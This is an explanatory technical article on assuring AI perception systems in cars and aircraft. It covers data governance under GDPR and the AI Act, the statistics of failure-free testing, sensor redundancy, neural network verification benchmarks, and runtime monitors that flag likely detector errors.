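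Their paper, a preprint due in the PROFES 2026 conference proceedings, is a systematic review of data problems in AI-driven embedded systems, which are computers built into machines such as cars and factory equipment. They searched three databases for studies from January 2020 to February 2026. After removing duplicates, they had 693 records, of which they read 32 in full and kept 27. They identified 16 concerns. Five relate to the source and handling of data, including provenance, versioning and tampering, and 11 to its content, such as missing values and changes in distribution. Six of the 27 studies dealt with tampering and only three with label quality.

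The review sorts the methods for assessing and managing these problems into eight categories. Monitoring in operation is the largest, with 11 studies, while only three studies cover protecting training data or model updates. No study covers the whole lifecycle. Gopinath and colleagues think this imbalance matters because a fault that enters before training can become part of the baseline a monitor uses to check new inputs. A monitor whose baseline includes the annotator's altered frames might not flag people with the logo as unusual.

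They drew this pattern from several studies and say no single study validates all of it. One simulation of aircraft hydraulics supports part of it. As sensors drifted, the recall (the share of true cases found) of the model that learned from their data fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the influence of the corrupted data afterwards recovered much of the loss.

Other studies reduce data quality to a single trust score. In one experiment with artificial noise, the score fell as prediction error rose, with a correlation of −0.95. But such a score is well suited to measuring noise, and it could stay high even if annotators consistently left out people on scooters.

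The review's counts probably understate the research on governance. The search required a term such as "trustworthy" or "data trust", so it could have missed a paper on label audits that used no such term. The first author also selected and coded the papers alone. The finding that no study covers the full lifecycle is therefore well supported for these 27 papers but less certain for the field.

### Deletion requests

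EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to demand that a company erase their personal data. When the woman with the umbrella makes such a request, the carmaker first has to find the footage of her. She isn't a customer and the dataset doesn't contain her name, so the search depends on the place and time she gives. The carmaker then has to delete the original clip, the labelled frames, any backups and the annotation company's copies.

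After that, release 12 no longer exists in full, and nobody can exactly repeat the training or the tests that used it. The carmaker can partly make up for this by keeping an entry for the deleted recording that lists the conditions it covered and when and why it was deleted, but nothing that identifies her. It can then repeat the tests on the remaining data and record the difference. Keeping such entries also helps with a wider conflict between the AI Act, which requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a product goes on the market, and data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Providers can often keep documentation about the recordings after deleting the recordings themselves.

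One deletion usually makes little difference, but deletions aren't random. A wheelchair user who lives on a street that many of the cars use might account for 40 of the 380 encounters that the carmaker needed to measure its miss rate. If she asked for her data to be deleted, 340 would remain, and the dataset would no longer meet its requirement.

Deleting the frames also leaves version 4.1 of the detector unchanged, because its weights already reflect them. It is harder to say whether the law requires the carmaker to change the weights as well. If the carmaker retrains the network or uses an "unlearning" method to remove the frames' influence, the result is a new network that needs testing.

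Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* reports that the European Commission has proposed recognising AI development as a potential legitimate interest for processing personal data, with an unconditional right to object. More people may then object to the use of their data. A carmaker that relied on this interest would have to be able to find a person's recordings whenever that person objected.

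### When suppliers hold the data and the labels

Carmakers buy much of their software from suppliers, and increasingly buy recordings and labels too. Heyn and colleagues studied how this works in practice, separately from the ten interviews on training data and runtime monitors that Heyn also led. Between December 2021 and April 2022, they held seven group interviews of 90 to 120 minutes with 19 people from three carmakers, one supplier and one annotation company. They then presented their preliminary findings at a workshop for 25 people from industry, five of whom they had already interviewed, and asked the attendees to vote on which issues mattered most.

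The main complaint about labels was inconsistency. One interviewee said the same type of object could get different classes in successive images because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently". Another said annotators didn't know what to do when the instructions left something out. It was also unclear whether annotators should guess when unsure or mark the object as unclear. Some annotators work under time limits, such as 20 seconds an image, which can make their labels worse.

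Heyn and colleagues recommend focusing on consistent annotation rather than pixel-exact boxes. The votes only weakly support this, because consistency came first among the annotation issues with just five of 31 votes (16%), and correctness got four. The interviewees also reported impressions, rather than measurements, of what harms a network.

For the invented car, the advice is right at short range. Suppose the braking software estimates distance from the height of the box, and a person 1.7 metres tall appears 94 pixels high at 18 metres. A box two pixels too short makes the person seem 0.4 metres farther away, which matters much less than labelling a pedestrian as a signpost. At 100 metres the person is only 17 pixels high and the same two-pixel error adds 13 metres, so a system for fast roads would need both consistency and precision.

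The interviews also showed that business arrangements make evidence harder to obtain. Suppliers treat development details as intellectual property and often show them only at on-site reviews. Customers may give suppliers requirements as abstract as never missing a pedestrian. But a carmaker that has to defend itself in court needs to know what data its supplier used, and one interviewee said that believing the supplier wouldn't be enough. Customers also can't judge how reliable the labels are without a description of the annotation process.

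Heyn and colleagues advise carmakers to replace conventional purchasing with closer partnerships, and to accept that they can only develop a data specification in steps. This advice is realistic, but each step can change what a label means. If version 3 of the specification leaves out people on scooters and version 4 includes them, a release that mixes the two versions will label those people inconsistently. The partners can keep revising the specification as long as each release uses a single version throughout.

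For the same reason, the contract should give the invented carmaker the right to see the label instructions, audit the labels, and keep using the data and labels after it ends. Otherwise, a supplier's bankruptcy could leave the carmaker unable to repeat its own safety tests.

Five companies and 19 people are a small sample for conclusions about an industry. Heyn and colleagues call the Swedish car industry representative of the worldwide one because of its international owners and subsidiaries, but they don't compare it with the industry in other countries. The interviews date from 2021 and 2022, so they can't show how newer labelling tools have changed the work.

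### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act sets legal requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems. It affects cars and aircraft only indirectly. Both fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I, and *Article 2* does not include Article 10 among the few provisions that apply to high-risk systems in those products. Instead, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* shows, the Act amends the laws for those sectors so that rules made under them must take its high-risk requirements into account. Article 10 applies directly to products in Section A, which in the 2024 Act included medical devices. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act shows that the Commission may limit this direct application where a sector's own law gives equal or better protection.

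The European Commission's *Article 10*, in a version that includes the amendments of July 2026, sets requirements for training, validation and testing data. Paragraph 2, on governance, requires developers to have suitable practices for design choices, for collecting data and recording their origin, and for preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must also state what they assume the data measure, assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for and correct bias, and identify gaps. The paragraph gives special attention to bias when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A detector whose uncertainty decides which clips the cars upload is an example, because it helps to choose its own training data.

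Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The Commission's summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible" and says that datasets must be free of errors. The summary isn't legally binding, and no company could meet that standard with a million labels. The Act's preamble makes clear that the datasets include the labels (*Recital 67*, Mishcon de Reya).

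Developers may meet these criteria with a combination of datasets. This helps with the conflict between including enough rare cases and keeping true proportions. For example, a carmaker could use one test set that matches real traffic and another with extra wheelchair users. Paragraph 4 adds that data must reflect the setting where people will use the system, so recordings from a warm country would be poor data for developing a car sold in Norway. For high-risk systems that don't involve training a model, the requirements apply only to testing data.

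Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for an acceptable error rate or a sufficient number of encounters. A developer can therefore offer a clean audit of 3,000 labels as evidence, but that audit is not a legal threshold. This leaves room for very different products, but it also means that two developers could set error limits of 0.1% and 2% and both claim to comply. Each would have to justify its limit based on the hazard.

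The amendments also moved the rules on using sensitive data to correct bias out of Article 10 and into a new Article 4a. Suppose the maker of a skin-cancer detector wants to compare how well the detector works across ethnic groups. The maker may use data on ethnic origin only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. If it deletes them after correcting one version of the detector, it may have no data on ethnic origin left to check whether the bias has returned in the next version.

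## What tests and proofs can show about a trained model

A test estimates how often a trained detector fails. Testers can try anything the cars meet on the road, but they struggle to show that failures are very rare. A proof shows that the detector never fails in a stated way, even rarely, on any input in a stated set, but it needs a property that somebody can write as a formula.

### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

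Suppose the detector fails in each encounter with probability p, and encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers can rule out any p that would have made such a run unlikely, for example less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, this becomes

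n ≥ 3/p

About 3/p trials without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. This rule gives the 60,000 encounters needed for a limit of 1 in 20,000. A detector whose true failure rate is exactly p still has a 5% chance of passing.

The rule also works for hours of driving if failures occur at a constant rate. If each car drives an hour a day, the invented fleet drives 3.65 million hours a year.

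| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 820 years |

A single failure during testing raises the time needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour from 30 million hours to about 47 million, or 13 years. The engineers would presumably also fix the fault, and would then be testing a different detector.

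### Why a million frames are not a million trials

Counting frames instead of encounters makes test results look much better. If each encounter lasts ten seconds and fills 300 frames, a million frames contain only about 3,333 encounters.

Because errors tend to repeat within an encounter, statisticians calculate an effective number of trials. Let N be the number of frames, m the number per encounter, and ρ the correlation between the results for any two frames in an encounter. A correlation of 0 means that the results are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always the same. With ρ = 0.9,

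N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.9) ≈ 3,700

A million frames without a miss therefore support the claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,200, not 1 in 330,000. This bound is approximate because the formula strictly describes the precision of an average.

The effective sample size also depends on how quickly the correlation fades with time. If it is 0.9 between neighbouring frames, 0.81 at two frames apart, 0.73 at three, and keeps falling at that rate, the million frames count as about 54,000 independent frames. Engineers should therefore measure the correlation or count encounters instead of frames.

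Encounters can be correlated too. If the 3,333 encounters came from commuters who each passed the same bus stop 20 times, and encounters with the same commuter had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would provide only about as much evidence as 320 independent encounters.

### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing software for very low failure rates would take far too long. They also argued that redundancy doesn't solve the problem. Several teams could write separate versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. Multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities gives a tiny failure probability for the whole system, but this calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Confirming independence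 at such low rates takes as much testing as confirming the system's failure probability directly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), treating probability as a degree of belief. If testers start with almost no knowledge of a system and it runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%. After eight years without a failure, the invented fleet would have about a 50% chance of another eight. Other evidence, such as a careful development process, can raise that probability. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that adding such evidence to test results could justify claiming a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

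Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a fatality. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

At the same speed, the invented fleet would need only three years. But those cars belong to customers, so the company would get the evidence only after it had put the system on the road.

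### Prior evidence, near-misses and simulation

One reply is that engineers already have some evidence before testing begins. Suppose an assessor, relying on earlier products and design reviews, considers failure rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ per hour equally likely. The chance that the fleet drives for a year without a failure is 2.6% at the first rate and 99.6% at the second. After such a year, by Bayes' rule, the assessor should be about 97% sure that the rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

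That conclusion depends on leaving out the rates in between. If the assessor had given equal weight to 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, the same year of driving would leave about 1% of the weight on 10⁻⁶, 49% on 10⁻⁸ and 50% on 10⁻⁹. The driving almost eliminates 10⁻⁶ but hardly separates the other two, so any confidence in 10⁻⁹ over 10⁻⁸ has to come from the prior evidence.

Near-misses provide more data than crashes. If the cars had one crash in 10 million hours and 1,000 near-misses for every crash, the fleet would record about 365 near-misses a year, enough to measure their rate to within about 10%. Converting that rate to a crash rate requires the ratio of near-misses to crashes, which engineers can only learn from crashes. A new version may also change the ratio, because some faults, such as detecting everyone slightly late, cause many near-misses, and others, such as never detecting people lying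 in the road, may cause none before the first crash.

Simulation can provide millions of encounters. Engineers can also use importance sampling, which simulates rare dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then gives them less weight in the results. If one encounter in a million is dangerous, 100,000 ordinary runs will probably contain none. Sampling dangerous encounters 10,000 times as often produces about 1,000 of them, each counted as one ten-thousandth of an encounter. This reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself, such as making pedestrians too easy to see.

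### BMW's framework for redundant sensors

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* combines these replies with redundancy. It describes the safety process for BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. BMW and its partners wrote the paper, and they call relying on field testing alone the "approval trap". They chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, not realism.

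The system has to cause injuries less often than human drivers do. In the example, human drivers cause 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for both together. The team divides the acceptable risk among hazard scenarios and calculates each one as

injury rate = rate of the scenario × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

In one scenario, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours. A car that doesn't react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal, so a system that never reacted would cause 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour. The team allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, so the system can fail to react in at most 5 in 10 million cases. Showing this directly would take six million trials without a failure, by the 3/p rule.

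Instead, the design uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes when at least two of them detect the obstacle. Suppose that in 1,000 trials the three sensors miss it 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework estimates each failure probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

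p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Reaching that estimate by testing the complete system would take roughly 100,000 trials without a failure, so redundancy reduces the testing needed about a hundredfold. The estimate is still 22 times the limit for the blocked lane.

This figure is also an average over the possible failure probabilities, not a 95% upper limit. Using the 95% upper limit for each sensor (about 3.0, 4.7 and 6.3 failures per 1,000 trials) gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, almost six times as high. That is pessimistic, because all three sensors are unlikely to be at their limits at once, but whoever writes a safety argument should state which kind of figure it uses.

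The independence assumption matters even more. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 makes two sensors fail at once. The system then fails at least once in 10,000 encounters, nine times the estimate, but there is a 90% chance that 1,000 trials would include no such encounter. Ruling out a joint failure rate above 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ by testing would take about 270,000 trials without one. Butler and Finelli raised this objection about software, and it applies equally to sensors.

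The framework addresses the objection and gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar can both fail to distinguish from the background. The team uses different types of sensor, trains its networks on separate datasets, and looks for conditions that affect several parts of the system. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. The team represents these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, so that the calculation doesn't treat the effects as unrelated.

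To find such conditions, engineers run planned experiments on a test track. One example compares two plans for studying four factors: the obstacle's sideways position, its angle, the car's speed and rain. The first plan changes one factor at a time, in 100 runs. The second tries all 16 combinations of high and low settings, in 96 runs. Only the second shows that the angle matters, because the first varied the angle only at low speed. The data are artificial, and the formula behind them gives the angle no effect at that speed.

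The team also records the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, so a thousand runs provide a thousand measurements instead of one or two failures. It fits a statistical model to the distances and treats complete failures separately.

A simulation then draws 100,000 encounters from the fitted models. In the blocked-lane example, a severe or fatal injury occurs in 5.6 of every 100,000 encounters, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. The car's speed appears to be the main cause in the simulation, so the team limits how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

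The simulation's margin of error, about 19%, covers chance in the random draws but not influences that the team left out of the model. Dependence between failures is also hard to estimate when failures are rare, according to the framework itself. The calculation also excludes ordinary programming faults, which the team controls through development standards. BMW reports that the system performs as expected on the road but gives no supporting figures.

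The method is still much better than multiplying sensor failure rates and simply assuming that the failures are independent. It makes each assumption visible, so an assessor can challenge it. But it cannot turn 1,000 trials into direct evidence about causes of joint failure that nobody has thought of.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on its training data. One of the simplest uses the number of bits k needed to store the network. With n independent training examples, and with 95% probability,

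true error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + 3) ÷ 2n)

The bound grows with k because a larger set of possible networks is more likely to include one that fits the training examples by chance. A network with 13,000 weights, about the size of those in the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, needs 416,000 bits at 32 bits per weight. With 800,000 independent training examples, its true error rate could be up to 42 percentage points above its training error rate. For a network with a million weights, the formula gives 372 points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

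A separate test set gives a much smaller margin. The developers choose the network before they see the test results, so the k term disappears. With 100,000 independent examples, the margin is 0.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. If those examples are correlated video frames equivalent to only 370 independent trials, the margin grows to 6.4 points.

Researchers have developed tighter bounds that replace k with other measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights. In the MLEAP aviation project, Galibert and colleagues tried several of these bounds on small datasets, then on the project's aviation tasks. For moderately sized networks, some bounds were precise enough to increase confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but for deep networks the results were inconclusive. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some measures based on weight size correlate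 negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on one may perform worse on new data.

Even a tight bound would be weak evidence that the pedestrian detector is safe. It limits the average error over inputs from the same source as the training data, so the bound could hold even if the detector missed every wheelchair user. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

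### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region. Most networks contain units that compute max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network with two such units shows how a verifier works:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million values of x would leave the values in between untested. A verifier calculates with the whole range instead. Each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at once, which no single x can cause.

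The verifier can tighten the result by splitting the range. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit gives 0 and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the property.

It can also bound each unit with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, the first unit never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so this method proves the property without splitting. Keeping x in the formulas preserves the link between the units, which the simple ranges lost.

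Modern verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting. They stop when they have proved the property for every piece, found an input that violates it (a counterexample), or run out of time. Splitting can take a very long time, because 300 units that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

ACAS Xu became the standard test for these methods. It has 45 small networks of 300 units each. Each network has five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved many of the properties and found counterexamples to two. The checks took from seconds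 to days, and some never finished.

The same properties now serve as a benchmark in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. On the first 28 cases, a tool called PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.1 seconds per case. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement, and the later cases may be harder.

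Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Its results on some of the benchmarks show what verifiers can handle:

| Benchmark | Cases | Proven | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
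| Vision transformers (a newer type of image network) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers with a slightly moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The object detector is the most similar to the one in the invented car. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a high-definition frame has 767 times as many values. The largest classifier shows that the size of the region to check can be an obstacle, as well as the number of weights. Some of its cases change only one pixel, which leaves a much smaller region to check than changing every pixel would.

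Finding a counterexample can be as useful as a proof. Two of the three versions of the traffic-sign classifier were right on more than 95% of German test images, and the third on about 82%. For each version, the benchmark's organisers picked three images and five limits on how far each pixel could change. The winning entry found a damaging change in 36 of the 45 cases and couldn't prove any of the other nine safe.

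Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect answers, or counterexamples that were missing or invalid, from eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such error, and another tool had 955, most of them caused by a late bug. The competition penalises a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, and received full points. But the benchmark's creators had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed.

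A carmaker shouldn't rely on a proof just because no one has refuted it. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also treat the model's arithmetic as exact, but the car's computer rounds numbers, which can change the model's output near a decision boundary.

A proof about ACAS Xu's advice also doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart. To show that, engineers have to bound the advice, calculate every position the aircraft could reach by following it, and repeat the process from those positions. Galibert and colleagues describe this approach, called reachability analysis, as a strength of formal methods. Each round can loosen the bounds, so after many rounds they may be too loose to rule out a collision.

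### Why nobody can prove "recognises every pedestrian"

A verifier needs one formula for the inputs and another for the acceptable outputs. For ACAS Xu, the input condition "straight ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges of distance, angle and speed. For the pedestrian detector, the input formula would have to describe every arrangement of pixels that shows a person, and nobody can write that specification.

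One way to get closer is to verify the detector together with a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the generator makes a picture of a car ahead from five numbers, one for the car's distance and four for the surroundings. The tools must show that the network given this picture estimates the distance roughly correctly. The winner proved eight of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can make from the permitted numbers, but not real scenes it can't produce, such as one with a kind of scooter missing from its training data.

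Most proofs about image networks therefore concern robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer. For an image x₀, the proof covers every image in which each colour value differs from its value in x₀ by at most a small amount ε. If the network correctly finds a pedestrian in x₀, the proof shows that no change within this limit, whether random noise or deliberate tampering, can make it miss that person.

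A proof like this covers far more images than testers could try, but those images are all nearly identical. Galibert and colleagues note that most properties engineers can currently verify are local in this way, except when a network has few inputs. The proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right, so a detector that never reports anyone would still count as perfectly robust.

Ordinary changes on the road can exceed ε. Suppose a verifier allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by 2. If a person in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, the values along the coat's edge may change by 200. The benchmark with the moving camera addresses this by calculating how each pixel changes as the camera moves. But the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a car's vibration.

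Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for some of the best networks of this type, which sort small photographs into ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2, one network classified 84% of the original photographs correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 66%. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8, classified 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%. A pedestrian detector with 57% accuracy would be useless even if its robustness were proven.

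Testing robustness by adding noise or searching for harmful changes takes less computation than proving it, and works on larger networks. But a search can find nothing even when harmful changes exist. One benchmark contains counterexamples designed to be hard for the most common search method to find. A simple tool that used that method found none, while the winning tool found 45 in 60 cases.

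## Monitors that run beside the model

Testing and proof cannot show that the hypothetical detector will work on every frame it processes, so the carmaker also needs a runtime monitor that triggers a safe response when the car should not rely on the detector.

The monitor has to detect the problem, software has to decide what to do, and a fallback has to make the car safe in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that detection alone cannot prevent harm.

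Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the monitor needs ten frames, a third of a second, to raise an alarm. If the fallback is to warn the driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds, the car travels almost 30 metres before it slows and another 13.8 metres while stopping. It therefore stops in time only if the pedestrian is at least 43 metres away when the problem starts. Automatic braking reduces this distance to 23 metres because it removes the driver's reaction time.

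*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves the alarm. Practitioners have trouble writing such specifications, partly because it is unclear what a monitor should detect.

### Three questions about one frame

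*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario and colleagues, classifies monitors by the question they answer:

- **ODD monitors:** is the system within its operational design domain?
- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors:** does this input resemble the training data?
- **Model-scope monitors:** will this particular model fail on this input?

The answers can differ for the same frame. Suppose the invented car's ODD covers speeds up to 50 km/h.

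| Frame | Within the ODD? | Like the training data? | Detector correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a sunny street, car at 70 km/h | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rider on a new kind of scooter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person in a grey coat against a grey wall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wheelchair user on an unlit road | Yes | No | No |

A perfect ODD monitor would reject only the frame taken at 70 km/h, and it would need the speedometer reading to do that. A perfect OOD monitor would catch the missed wheelchair user but would also reject the scooter rider, even though the detector had found them. Only a model-scope monitor could catch the missed person in the grey coat.

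Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make a similar distinction using traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign with few training images is a gap in the data. If the network failed to learn a sign because developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, that is a gap in the model. Engineers could deal with the Chinese sign by restricting where the car drives, with the rare sign by collecting more images, and with the unlearned sign by changing the training.

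### Rules on measured conditions

The simplest monitors compare measurements with written limits. Engineers write down the permitted range for each condition in the ODD that the system can measure, then program a check that runs before the network does. For the runway detector that Dario and colleagues studied, the program reads the aircraft's position and attitude and rejects the image if any of six values is out of range, such as a roll of more than 10 degrees to either side.

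These rules are ordinary software, so engineers can trace and verify them in the usual way. But they can check only what the system measures. The ODD for the runway detector also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, and the monitor couldn't check this because the images came with no weather data. A car may need another learned component to decide whether rain is light or heavy. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that it can be uncertain whether a condition such as rain or night holds, while monitors typically report only whether a limit has been violated.

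### Distance in feature space

Features are the numbers that a network computes in its intermediate layers. Images that look alike to the network have similar features, so a monitor can measure how far a new frame is from the training data. One common method works like this:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network, store the features of each, and scale them to length 1.
2. In operation, the monitor computes the features of the new frame and its distance to the fifth-nearest stored image.
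3. It raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold, chosen for example so that 95% of ordinary validation frames pass.

With only two features, a new frame might be at (1, 0) and its fifth-nearest neighbour at (0.8, 0.6). The distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63, which would trigger an alarm if the threshold were 0.5. Using the fifth neighbour instead of the nearest stops a single odd training image from making a strange frame look familiar.

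Researchers usually call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Dario and colleagues reserve that term for monitors that look only at the input and any data that accompany it. They class this method as model-scope monitoring because features depend on both the image and how the network interprets it, so a large distance doesn't show which of the two is unusual.

### Why unfamiliar inputs are a poor guide to errors

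A monitor has to catch the model's wrong outputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they do this, instead of by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

One of their examples is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them by a factor of two. A perfect OOD monitor would reject every brightened image and accept every original. On 10,000 images of each kind, it would catch 1,960 of the network's 2,590 errors (76%) but also reject 8,040 correct answers. If only one image in 100 were brightened, the monitor would catch 3% of the errors, because nearly all of them would be on original images.

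Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect monitor in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. In 18 scenarios, the unfamiliar images showed things the network had no class for, so its answers were bound to be wrong. Even in those scenarios, the perfect monitor typically missed more than 7% of all errors. It did worse when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting unfamiliar inputs or on detecting errors.

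Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network misjudges, so the monitor learns to accept some errors. Leaving out the misjudged images raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were justified.

The case for scoring monitors on how well they detect the model's errors is convincing, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, uses the same standard. But engineers still need some check for unfamiliar inputs, because a monitor trained to recognise errors is itself less reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

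### Predicting when a detector misses someone

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed a person:

1. They ran the detector on about 64,000 labelled photographs and marked each photograph "safe" if it had found everyone, and "unsafe" otherwise.
2. For each photograph, they took the detector's internal features and a summary from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels.
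3. They trained two small networks to turn these into two lists of 64 numbers, which point in similar directions for safe photographs and different directions for unsafe ones.
4. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if the angle between the two lists is more than about 32 degrees.

Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an input that makes no sense to either network should trigger an alarm. The researchers set the angle to give 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs. They then measured what share of people the detector had found in the images that the monitor accepted:

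| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| Failure prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, feature distance was hardly better than rejecting images at random, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument. Failure prediction more than halved the share of people missed, but the detector still missed about one in six people in the accepted images. Failure prediction's advantage shrank on unfamiliar images, and feature distance did better on sketches. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but its results for the unfamiliar ones average 34.2%.

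The distance method also had no examples of failures to learn from, so the comparison favours failure prediction. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier that used the same labels and both sets of features, the classifier reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the labels and the extra network, not the angle. Running the extra network takes time, which the researchers did not measure. They suggest checking only some frames, but checking every tenth frame could delay an alarm by a third of a second.

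### The runway-detection experiment

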